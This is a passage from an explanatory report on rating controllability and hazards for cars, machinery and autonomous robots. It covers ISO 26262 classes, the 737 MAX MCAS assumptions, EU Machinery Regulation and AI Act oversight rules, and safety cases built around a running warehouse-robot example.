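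As with the stop trials, 20 successes out of 20 support a rate of only about 85%, which is below the 90% minimum for C2. The standard gives the 85% figure and accepts it as sufficient.

The test is also quite hard to pass. If 95% of all drivers can control a failure, which is well within C2, the chance that all 20 drivers in the test succeed is only 36%.

To support a C1 rating, a team would need to test about 300 drivers without a failure, which may not be feasible according to the standard. C3 needs no evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone's reactions. Analysts are therefore least likely to have tested C1, the rating that relaxes the requirements most.

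Most ratings rely on expert judgement. Monkhouse considers this viable for conventional cars, since the industry has developed its products slowly and the driver's controls have hardly changed in a century. A European project called CAST provides some support for her view. It simulated vehicle failures and found that the results correlated with ratings that analysts had made at their desks beforehand, although those analysts were judging people who were already driving.

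### What Boeing assumed about pilots

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, so a flight-control function called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

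Hazard ratings in aviation involve the same kind of judgement, although they don't use the classes C0 to C3. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, pull against it, trim the aircraft back and, if necessary, use an existing procedure to switch off the motor.

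Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tail surface, not the sensor failure that caused it. That failure also sets off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shakes the control column. The test pilots therefore dealt with one clear symptom, while the Lion Air crew had to work out what several simultaneous warnings had in common.

Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their final report (2019) that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, and that they had contributed to the acceptance of a design with a single sensor. US rules don't let a single failure cause a catastrophic condition, so a higher rating would have ruled out that design. A US House committee later published documents in which Boeing put a typical pilot's reaction time at about four seconds and noted that the result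 could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but they couldn't then move the tail surface by hand and soon lost control. The outcome depended on speed, timing and workload as well as whether the pilots knew the procedure.

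The equivalent mistake with the car's brakes would be to test 20 drivers without the warning lights, chimes and messages that a real failure would trigger. A controllability test should start with the fault, so that people experience everything it causes.

### The machinery counterpart

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, uses a simpler scheme. It also has three ratings, but each has only two values:

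- Severity is S1 for slight, normally reversible injuries and S2 for serious injuries or death.
- Frequency of exposure is F1 if people are seldom or briefly exposed to the hazard and F2 if they are exposed often or for long periods.
- The possibility of avoiding harm is P1 if people can avoid it under certain conditions and P2 if they hardly can.

The result is a required performance level from a to e, where e demands the most reliable control system. The warehouse robot rates S2 because it can kill or permanently injure someone when it carries a heavy load at 2 m/s, and F2 because the pickers share its aisles all day. Its braking function therefore needs performance level d if people can avoid the harm, and e if they can't. Level e allows a tenth of the rate of dangerous failures that level d allows.

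A trained picker facing the robot from six metres away has a realistic chance of stepping aside, which suggests P1. The picker at the blind corner has three quarters of a second, and the one kneeling with her back to the robot may never see it. Both cases suggest P2. The same brakes have to protect all three people, so the designers should build them to level e, unless a standard for this type of machine sets the level directly.

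The machinery scheme doesn't require designers to estimate what percentage of people would escape. They don't have to invent a number, but they can also more easily choose P1 without evidence. Designers should consider how suddenly the hazard arises, whether there is room to escape, and whether the people nearby are trained. A team that chooses P1 should record how it judged these factors, because the choice relaxes the requirement by one level.

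### When the driver and the software share control

The car and machinery schemes both assume that analysts know who will react. For cars, that is a driver who is always in charge and aware of the surroundings. Monkhouse identifies a further assumption that the driver can carry on safely if a faulty system switches off. This is reasonable for a conventional car, because the driver already has both hands on the wheel if the cruise control fails and switches off.

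In a more automated car, a driver who has been reading email for 20 minutes may be legally responsible but unaware of the surroundings, and switching the system off then leaves nobody driving. Analysts who copy a C1 rating from an older car also copy the assumption that the driver is paying attention.

Monkhouse argues that shared control can itself cause hazards, and that analysts should look for such causes directly as long as vehicles rely on people for safety. Her method lists the driving tasks and who is responsible for each. It then applies STPA, a form of hazard analysis that covers unsafe control actions arising from interactions between people, software and surroundings, as well as from failed parts. For example, the driver and the software might each leave a steering correction to the other. The method produces a catalogue of scenarios that could end in a loss, which analysts could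 use to check the assumptions behind a controllability class.

She applied the method to several driving features, and a team from Oxbotica, a British developer of driverless vehicles, analysed a highly automated feature. She describes the method as a proof of concept that still needs testing in ordinary product development.

### Vehicles without a driver

Schildbach writes that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 for automated vehicles from Level 3 upwards, because the person inside may be unable to control the vehicle. His examples are people who are blind or disabled, or who have never learned to drive. These examples fit Levels 4 and 5 better than Level 3, where someone has to be ready to take over. C3 is still a sensible default at Level 3 whenever the harm could occur before that person responds.

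The ASIL of a C3 event still depends on severity and exposure. In the last column of the ASIL table, an S3 event ranges from A to D depending on exposure, and a light injury in a rare situation remains at QM. Rating events C3 mainly removes the reductions in ASIL that a good driver's control would have justified.

C3 covers every failure that fewer than 90% of drivers could control, so a failure that 85% could control gets the same class as one that nobody can. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) ask whether autonomy needs a "C4" class. They also ask how much credit a designer can take for an emergency button, given that the passenger may be asleep. A designer can take no credit for the warehouse robot's stop button if the event is over before the supervisor can press it.

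A driver can also remain in the analysis by accident. Many driverless vehicles are ordinary ones with an automation kit added, and the manufacturer of the original vehicle assumed that it would have a driver. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that the kit has to supply every human reaction for which the original analysis took credit. From experience, they list some that are easy to miss:

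- pressing the brake pedal much harder after the power assistance fails
- keeping the vehicle under control after a tyre bursts
- planning a path after debris has shattered the windscreen
- stopping by starlight after the headlights fail at speed

Suppose the manufacturer rated loss of power assistance as C1 because nearly every driver can press the pedal harder, and so built the system to ASIL B. If the kit's actuator can't press that hard, nobody will, so the event is now C3 and, at S3 and E4, needs ASIL D. The part is unchanged and still has its certificate, but the certification relied on a driver being able to press harder.

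Koopman and colleagues recommend getting the original assumptions from the manufacturer or reconstructing them, then checking that the automation can do what the driver would have done. If the kit's designers can't get this information, as is often the case, they should analyse the vehicle's components for failures themselves and assume that any defect reported in comparable vehicles on the road can occur in theirs. Reported defects include sudden acceleration, delayed braking, and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the vehicle's direction of travel.

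The warehouse robot could have the same problem. If its makers bought the wheeled base from a company that sells it as a ride-on tug, the brake rating may be based on a rider standing on the back with a hand on a lever.

### A driverless truck on the hard shoulder

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, but Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) published one in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. It covers a truck that follows maintenance crews along the hard shoulder of German motorways to shield them from traffic. The truck travels at up to 12 km/h with nobody aboard.

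They rated controllability by what the people around the truck could do, which is consistent with ISO 26262's definition, rather than assigning C3 to everything. Their ratings vary widely, as this selection shows.

| Event | Who could avoid the harm | S | E | C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck drifts slowly into the nearest lane, in plain view | Approaching drivers, easily | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
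| It drifts in the same way, hidden behind a lorry | The driver following that lorry, normally | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| It steers too sharply and veers across the motorway | Hardly anyone | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| It fails to stop for a person standing in front of a halted car | That person, by stepping aside | S2 | E2 | C1 | QM |
| It hits a halted car with people inside | Hardly anyone | S0 | E2 | C3 | QM |

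The team originally treated sharp steering as part of the broader hazard of leaving the hard shoulder, so the cameras, control software and actuators all had to meet ASIL D. They later limited how far the automated system could turn the wheels. The truck could then only drift slowly, which gave other drivers more time to react and lowered the broader hazard to ASIL B. The limit had to meet ASIL D because the lower ratings depend on it. This is a good way to earn a better controllability class, because the designers changed the machine and built the part responsible for the improvement to the original standard.

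The team gave figures for some ratings. One hazard is that the truck brakes unexpectedly while a driver is taking it to the site in a convoy, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The team assumed a gap of 35 metres and a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At 90 km/h, that driver stops in time if the truck brakes at 4 m/s², but not if it brakes harder than about 5.7 m/s². This fits the team's ratings of C2 for braking at 4 m/s² and C3 for maximum braking.

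Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that the severity and controllability ratings otherwise came entirely from experts. For one fault, a display that shows the wrong operating mode, they rate controllability C1 in the table, with the same explanation they use for C2 elsewhere. The event therefore gets ASIL A instead of B. They may have had an unstated reason, or this may be a mistake.

The rating for the person in front of the halted car is more debatable. Stepping away from a truck at 12 km/h is easy for someone who sees it coming, but not for someone crouching to change a wheel. A C3 rating would raise the event only to ASIL A, because such encounters are rare, but ordinary quality management would no longer be enough for obstacle detection.

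This approach seems better than assigning C3 automatically, as long as the analysts name the people whose reactions they are relying on. C3 should remain the default when they can't. Stolte and colleagues themselves expect controllability to be generally very poor for Level 4 and 5 vehicles that carry passengers.

### Rating the fallback instead of the driver

In June 2026, Shinde and colleagues proposed replacing the driver's reaction with the vehicle's own fallback. They define four classes of transferability, the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback in time, with T0 as the best class.

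| Class | Fallback | How it might look on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Seamless and fully redundant | A second computer takes over and the delivery continues |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced performance | The robot pulls to the side of the aisle and brakes |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain | The robot stops in the middle of the aisle, sometimes late |
| T3 | None, or none that works in time | The robot coasts |

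The time limit is the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it leads to a hazardous event. For each class, a team must report the type of fault, the operating conditions, the sample size and what it counted as a failure. It must base the class on the lower confidence bound of the success rate, so a few successful trials aren't enough for a T0 rating. The supporting record includes how long the vehicle took to detect the fault and reach a safe state, and where it stopped.

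A fallback can be excellent on paper and fail in a particular place. Shinde and colleagues therefore calculate a gap:

gap = achievable class − designed class

If the warehouse robot's designers claim T1 but the robot can manage only T2 where pallets often block the side of the aisle, the gap is one, and the designers must qualify the claim, test more, or restrict where the robot works. A gap of two or more invalidates the claim for the conditions where it occurs. The Cruise car arguably had a gap of two. Its pullover would count as T1 by design, but with a woman underneath the car, pulling over created an unacceptable new risk, which is T3.

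The next step combines the fallback class with the predictability class from the four-channel monitor:

Cu = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. A robot with a T1 fallback that visitors find hard to anticipate (P2) gets 1 + 1 = 2, so its combined class is C2. In the aisle with the pallets, T2 and P2 give 2 + 1 = 3, so the combined class is C3.

| Combined class | Fallback and predictability classes that give it |
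|---|---|
| C0 | T0 with P0 or P1 |
| C1 | T0 with P2, or T1 with P0 or P1 |
| C2 | T0 with P3, T1 with P2, or T2 with P0 or P1 |
| C3 | Every other combination |

Shinde and colleagues present the rule as illustrative. Nobody has calibrated it on data from hazardous events, which they say standardisation would require. They use the fallback as the base because engineers can test it by deliberately introducing faults, whereas evidence about what observers expect is less certain. That is a reason to trust the fallback measurement more, but it doesn't show that a P2 result should change the rating by exactly one class.

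They also offer two alternatives. Experts can draw up a table for each type of scenario, or the rating can be the worse of the two classes. They describe the second option as conservative, and it is stricter than the main rule for T0 with P3, where it gives C3 instead of C2. But it is more lenient when both classes are mediocre, giving C2 instead of C3 for T2 with P2.

### Whether the combined class can lower an ASIL

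Shinde and colleagues state several times that the combined class must not relax an ASIL. They call it supplementary evidence that doesn't replace the standard's own controllability rating. But they also put it in the controllability column of the ASIL table and note that a good fallback and predictability lead to lower ASILs there.

These positions are hard to reconcile. For example, if a driverless car's brakes fail in an event rated S3 and E4, the usual C3 rating makes the event ASIL D. With T1 and P2, the combined class is C2 and the event is ASIL C. With T0 and P0, the class is C0 and the event is QM. The better the fallback performed in tests, the less rigorously the team would have to build the car's safety systems, potentially including the fallback itself.

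Shinde and colleagues partly guard against this by prohibiting double counting. In general, a team that counts a fallback towards controllability can't also count it as a safety measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL. But this rule doesn't determine how rigorously the team has to build the fallback. ISO 26262 avoids the problem by having analysts rate the hazard as if the system's own safety mechanisms didn't exist. The fallback is one of those mechanisms, so analysts count it only after the rating, as a measure that reduces the risk.

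The standard already gives credit for redundancy at that stage through ASIL decomposition. If two sufficiently independent elements can each satisfy a requirement, each may have a lower ASIL than the requirement. For example, an ASIL D braking requirement can become two ASIL B requirements for separate braking systems. The team then has to show that the systems are sufficiently independent, and a good success rate for the fallback isn't evidence of that.

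If a team starts from C3, as is usual for driverless vehicles, the combined class can only lower the ASIL or leave it unchanged, because C3 is the highest class. If the team follows the rule against relaxing the ASIL, the combined class therefore has no effect on it. It could have an effect where analysts have assigned a lower class because of bystanders' reactions, as with the truck on the hard shoulder. A combined class of C3 would then be a reason to review a C1 rating.

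## Using controllability evidence for certification and approval

Ratings and test results help the people who build a robot, but customers, certification bodies and authorities also have to decide whether to rely on them. People often call all of these decisions "certification", but there are at least four kinds, and each needs a different controllability claim.

### Four decisions that people call certification

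| Decision | Who makes it | What a controllability claim must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity to a standard | Usually the manufacturer | The edition and clause, the limit it sets, and the test result that meets it |
| Third-party certificate | An independent certification body | The exact model and software version, and the functions and conditions that the body examined |
| Type approval | A public authority, for every unit of a type | Results in the tests that the regulation prescribes, and proof that production units match the tested one |
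| Permit to operate | An authority or site owner, for one operator in one place | The place, the number of machines, the supervising staff and the plan for incidents |

A genuine certificate may cover only a small part of a system. If a test house certifies the warehouse robot's emergency-stop circuit, the certificate is good evidence that pressing the red button stops the robot. It isn't evidence about the person detector or the supervisor's console, which the test house didn't examine.

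The names of the European procedures add to the confusion. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists several assessment routes for machinery. Under internal production control, manufacturers check their own design. In an EU type-examination, an independent "notified body" examines the design, so the result is a third-party certificate and not a type approval, despite the name. Under full quality assurance, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, and under unit verification it examines each machine individually.

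American car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so there is no type approval. Some states require permits for driverless cars and can withdraw the permits at any time. A permit also depends on how the operator behaves. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the San Francisco collision, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

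Most warehouses need no permit for a robot, and the employer decides whether to use it. But *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* notes that robots for hazardous sites often need a regulator's approval, and recommends making every requirement traceable from the design to the finished system. For the warehouse robot, a reader should be able to trace the requirement "stops after half a second of radio silence" to the code that implements it and the test that checked it.

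### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, new machines fall under a directive from 2006, which assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a mobile machine's movement. The regulation excludes most road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. It covers companies that build machines for their own use, so a retailer that develops its own warehouse robots must comply.

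The warehouse robot would count as autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. The robot's control system has to perform those functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving the orders, so a manufacturer can't argue that the supervisor will brake for the pickers. That seems right, because the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop by itself and 10.4 metres if it has to wait for the supervisor.

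Self-propelled machines must also be able to slow down and stop safely under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions that the manufacturer allows. If the manual permits use on wet floors, braking tests on dry floors aren't enough.

#### What the supervisor may do

The European Union requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function lets a supervisor monitor the machine remotely, though not permanently, through a device that receives information and sends orders. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention.

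The supervisor in the warehouse example can also take over the driving. Anyone who guides a machine by remote control counts as a driver under the regulation, so in that mode the robot would also have to meet the rules for remote-controlled machinery. It would have to stop automatically in four situations:

- The driver loses control.
- The robot receives a stop signal.
- The robot detects a fault in a safety-related part.
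- No validation signal arrives within a set time.

The rules for the supervisory function leave two practical problems. One is that they permit the function's actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when the video freezes, which can hardly be the intention. A sensible design would stop the robot automatically when the picture fails and block only remote starts and movements.

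The other problem is the fallback, because the machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function isn't active. When the warehouse robot loses its radio link, it pulls to the side of the aisle before it brakes, and a strict reader might call that operating. But the regulation also requires that a lost connection never lead to a hazardous situation, and a robot that stops immediately in front of a fire door could create one. The manufacturer should explain the manoeuvre in the risk assessment and, if a notified body is involved, agree early with that body on whether it is acceptable.

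A supervisory function can be active while the supervisor isn't paying attention. The requirements set no response time and no maximum number of machines per person, so a company could technically comply with one supervisor for a hundred robots. However, the information operators need must not overload them, and the design must avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. An assessor could use these two requirements to challenge such a ratio.

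The regulation's section on stopping, which includes emergency stops, doesn't apply to a mobile machine's travelling function. On the warehouse robot, it covers the arm, while the wheels have to meet the braking rules instead. Where emergency stops are mandatory, they must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

#### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union sets extra requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year.

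Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazardous situation. The warehouse robot could learn which aisles are busy at noon, but it couldn't treat a lack of complaints as a reason to brake later.

Machinery that uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function needs assessment by a notified body. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers the warehouse robot's person detector. Its developers trained it with machine learning, but its behaviour stays fixed until the next update. One could argue that it evolved only during training and is now ordinary software. A cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body anyway, because failing to detect a picker is equally dangerous whether or not the detector is still learning.

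#### Planned actions

The provision closest to predictability is in the ergonomics section. Where relevant, a machine of this kind must respond appropriately to people and communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".

Operators are the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A picker who only works in the same aisle is an "exposed person", so the duty to explain planned actions arguably doesn't extend to the people who most need to know where the robot is going. A manufacturer can easily do more than the text requires, for example by testing the turn indicators with pickers as well as technicians.

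### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU AI Act has a more general requirement for human intervention. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. This last requirement combines intervention controllability with a safe end state, which ISO/IEC's two conditions don't require.

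Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to make a system robust. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must deal with feedback loops, in which biased output becomes the input for later decisions.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the act through the Digital Omnibus. The amendment kept the wording of Articles 14 and 15 but changed when they apply and which products they cover. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the act lists as high-risk, such as certain hiring systems, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

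The Omnibus made an exception for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so Articles 14 and 15 no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by Eurogip, a French organisation that deals with risks at work, concludes that machine makers in principle won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

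The Machinery Regulation should eventually cover the substance of the two articles. The European Commission has to add requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight and accuracy, and the additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that the machine meets the corresponding requirements.

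The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply without these additions for about 18 months after January 2027. The rules on supervision, braking and learning will already be in force, but nothing as explicit as Article 14's duty to help people resist over-reliance will apply to the warehouse robot's console. A manufacturer designing a robot now has good reason to test whether the console helps people resist over-reliance anyway, since the robot will probably still be on sale in 2028.

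The AI Act also classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. If the warehouse robots' cameras also feed software that scores the pickers, Article 14 will apply directly to that software from December 2027, because the exemption covers only AI that is high-risk as part of a machine.

### Robot arms and driverless vehicles

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for the complete application. The 2025 edition added the requirements on separation and contact force that used to be in TS 15066. It treats collaboration as a feature of the application, not of the robot, which is sensible because an arm that is safe with an empty gripper can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

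The standard requires emergency and protective stops. For manual operation near the arm, it also requires an enabling device, a switch that the operator has to hold in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm. The standard protects people mainly by keeping them at a distance or limiting the arm's speed and force, so they don't have to guess where the arm will go next. It covers the warehouse robot's arm better than the wheeled base. Following the standard creates a legal presumption of conformity in the EU only if the Official Journal lists the edition used for the Machinery Regulation.

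The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems in general. The existing Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping. Drafts of the new regulation required a safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and reports on problems after release. Under the treaty behind these regulations, a new regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after countries receive notice of it, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under this one in October 2026.

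UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based entirely on the safety case. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It lists topics that the safety case must address and common mistakes to avoid, but it doesn't set limits on braking distance or accident rate. A company can therefore conform by arguing well for a target it chose itself, so the target deserves as much scrutiny as the argument.

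| Rules | Human intervention | Fallback | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Remote stop, start and move to safety, where relevant | No operation without the supervisory function, and no hazard from a lost link | Planned actions explained to operators, where relevant |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Power to override and to interrupt | Halt in a safe state, with backup plans as one route to robustness | No requirement that bystanders can anticipate the system |
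| ISO 10218:2025 | Emergency stop, and an enabling device for manual operation | Protective stop | Protection mainly through distance, speed and force |
| UN drafts on automated driving | Depends on whether the vehicle has a user who can take over | Required | Safe interaction with other road users |
| UL 4600 | No reliance on a human driver | A topic for the safety case | Interaction with people is a topic for the safety case |

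ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in April 2024, is a technical specification rather than a full international standard. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing or on which agreement may come later. The document provides a "basic framework" for making AI systems controllable, and its catalogue entry names no certification scheme. ISO doesn't certify products itself, but a private body could offer a certificate. Anyone who receives one should ask which control points, states and handovers the body tested, because a framework leaves most of those choices to the developer.

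### A safety case for the warehouse robot

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the top claim of a safety case identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system, and the criteria for ability and acceptable risk. For the warehouse robot, it could read as follows:

*With software version 4.2, the robot can fetch boxes of up to 30 kg at up to 2 m/s among trained pickers on the dry, level floor of this warehouse, with at most twelve robots per supervisor, without unreasonable risk of injuring anyone.*

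"Unreasonable" must be defined with a number or a comparison, such as causing no more injuries per delivery than the forklift trucks the robots replace. Three of the sub-claims concern controllability and predictability.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Safe state.** The robot can always stop within the floor ahead that its sensors show as clear, and it holds its load while stopped. | Braking tests with a full load and worn brakes; calculated speed limits for blind corners; tests of the fallback with deliberate faults |
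| **Intervention.** The robot is stationary within 1.5 seconds of the supervisor pressing stop in at least 99% of cases. The supervisor also reaches every robot that asks for help before it becomes a hazard. | 299 stops without a failure, on different robots and shifts; tests with a broken link and with false commands; rehearsals in which all twelve robots need help at once |
| **Predictability.** At least 95% of trained pickers can tell which way the robot will turn two seconds before it does. | 59 pickers, each tested once, all correct; separate trials in which pickers have to step aside |

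For the fallback tests, Feng and colleagues suggest recording both the success rate and the time taken after each fault. A fallback that always works but takes eight seconds could still leave the robot in someone's way.

The safety argument depends mostly on the claim that the system can reach a safe state, because the supervisor can only deal with problems that develop more slowly. The argument shouldn't rely on predictability to prevent harm.

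Different kinds of evidence also make up for each other's weaknesses. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* recommends combining mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests. A proof can cover every speed and distance in the model, a simulation can try thousands of shelf layouts, and a physical test can reveal that the real brakes fade after an hour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds evidence from actual use, but warns that a lack of recorded harm may only mean that the system was used little or cautiously, or that people didn't report problems. It also recommends against combining all the evidence into a single score.

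#### A rebuttal that defeats the case

A reviewer could object that the person detector misses some pickers who are kneeling with their backs to the robot.

The robot then treats the floor as clear and drives on, the supervisor gets no alert, and the picker isn't looking. So all three sub-claims can be true while the top claim is false.

Suppose tests show that the detector misses 2% of kneeling pickers, and that the robots meet 20 of them per shift. The detector would then miss an average of 0.4 pickers per shift, or one every two or three shifts. No reasonable reviewer would accept the top claim on that basis, even though not every miss would end in a collision.

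More stop trials wouldn't help, but the designers could add a laser scanner near the floor that makes the robot brake for any object, whether or not the software recognises it as a person. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* similarly recommends putting a "governor", much like the monitor in run-time assurance, between a machine-learning component and the motors. For this problem, the governor also needs its own sensor.

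The company could also narrow the top claim to aisles without pickers and enforce that limit with gates. The robot would be less useful, but the claim could then be true.

### What voids the evidence

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. Many changes that invalidate test results fall well short of a "substantial modification," the threshold for reassessment under the European Union's Machinery Regulation. Such a modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that can't work without changes to the safety control system. Whoever makes the modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

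Manufacturers plan most software updates, so these usually aren't substantial modifications. But even a planned update can invalidate earlier test results. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes an impact analysis for each change that affects safety, with targeted tests after small changes and a new evaluation after large ones. It also warns against releasing an update merely because its average score has improved. For example, a new person detector might find 99.5% of all pickers, up from 99%, but miss 5% of kneeling pickers, up from 2%.

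The regulation requires that the machine be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation, and that a log of safety software versions remain available for five years after each upload. An investigator can then check whether the version running at the time of an accident is the one covered by the safety case.

A robot that learns while it works may effectively have a new version every day. The easiest solution is to collect data from the robots, train a new model elsewhere, and test it before release. The company could also let the robots learn only things that a fixed safety monitor keeps within bounds, such as their choice of route. The evidence about braking would then still apply, provided the routes stay within the tested area. The evidence about predictability might not, because pickers who had learned that heavy boxes go through aisle 4 would start to guess wrong when the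 routes changed.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must already include hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable at the time of sale. For a robot that learns routes, the assessment must cover the routes it could learn as well as those it takes on the first day.

Moving a robot to a second warehouse may invalidate its safety case even if its certificate remains valid because the robot hasn't changed. The new site may have a smoother floor, narrower aisles, a weaker radio signal and pickers who have never seen the robot. The software tests remain useful, but the team has to measure stopping distances on the new floor, check the radio link in every aisle and repeat the predictability tests with the new staff.

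**More robots per supervisor.** This change is the easiest to overlook because it may be just a new line in the staff rota. Suppose that, on average, each robot asks for help twice an hour and each request takes the supervisor 90 seconds. With twelve robots, the supervisor is busy for 36 minutes of every hour. The table shows the average wait in a simple queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others.

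| Robots per supervisor | Time busy per hour | Average wait before the supervisor starts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 minutes | 2.25 minutes |
| 18 | 54 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 20 | 60 minutes | The queue keeps building up |

Increasing the number of robots by 50% makes the average wait six times as long. The stop button works as before, so anyone who repeats only the 299 stop trials won't notice the problem.

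The Machinery Regulation probably wouldn't treat the extra robots as a modification of the machine. But it defines intended use as use that follows the manufacturer's instructions. If these set a maximum of 12 robots per supervisor, a warehouse that assigns 18 to one supervisor is outside the intended use, and its managers can't easily claim that they didn't know the limit. The limit therefore belongs in the manual as well as in the safety case.

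### Grading claims from T0 to T5

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a buyer comparing two robots may want something shorter. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) proposes six levels for how strong a claim the evidence supports. The last column gives examples for the warehouse robot.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No claim about deployment | A video of the robot fetching boxes, with no record of failures or human help |
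| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under continuous supervision | A fixed route in a fenced aisle while someone watches |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help | The robot drives by itself, but a person checks each pick |
| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions, with the ability to recognise when to stop or ask for help | The robot fetches specified boxes in tested aisles |
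| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without an immediate human response | The robot also restocks shelves, and puts its load down safely if its planner fails |
| T5 | A claim that remains justified as tasks, software and conditions change | The company reviews every change and withdraws any permission that the evidence no longer supports |

As an example of T3, the survey describes a warehouse robot that performs specified pick-and-place tasks with validated workspaces, loads and object types. That level wouldn't carry over to new tools or a public place.

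An assessor considers five things: ability, safety, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and the way people manage the system in use. The most useful part of the proposal is its rule that the level can't be higher than the weakest of the safety-critical ones supports. The warehouse robot, however well it delivers boxes, shouldn't get T3 for aisles where people work until the designers fix the detector. It might get T3 for the same aisles at night, when they are empty.

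The levels also don't measure intelligence or autonomy. A robot that runs on a very general AI model could remain at T1 or T2 if its monitoring or fallback is poor, while a simple industrial machine could reach T4 for a narrow job that its makers have tested thoroughly. Nor are the levels equivalent to those of driving automation, despite the similar numbers.

An assessor can lower the level if evidence expires, monitoring stops working, an incident remains unresolved, or the system or its surroundings change. For example, if the warehouse goes from 12 to 18 robots per supervisor, its T3 rating should lapse until someone repeats the rehearsals.

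The survey describes the hierarchy as analytical "rather than a certification scheme", so a supplier that advertises a "T4-certified" robot is claiming a certificate that the proposal doesn't provide for. The survey leaves numerical thresholds, acceptable risk and the need for independent assessment to standards for each field. Two honest assessors could therefore give the same robot different levels. For now, a buyer can use the levels to ask a supplier better questions, such as what evidence it has that its robot recognises when to stop.
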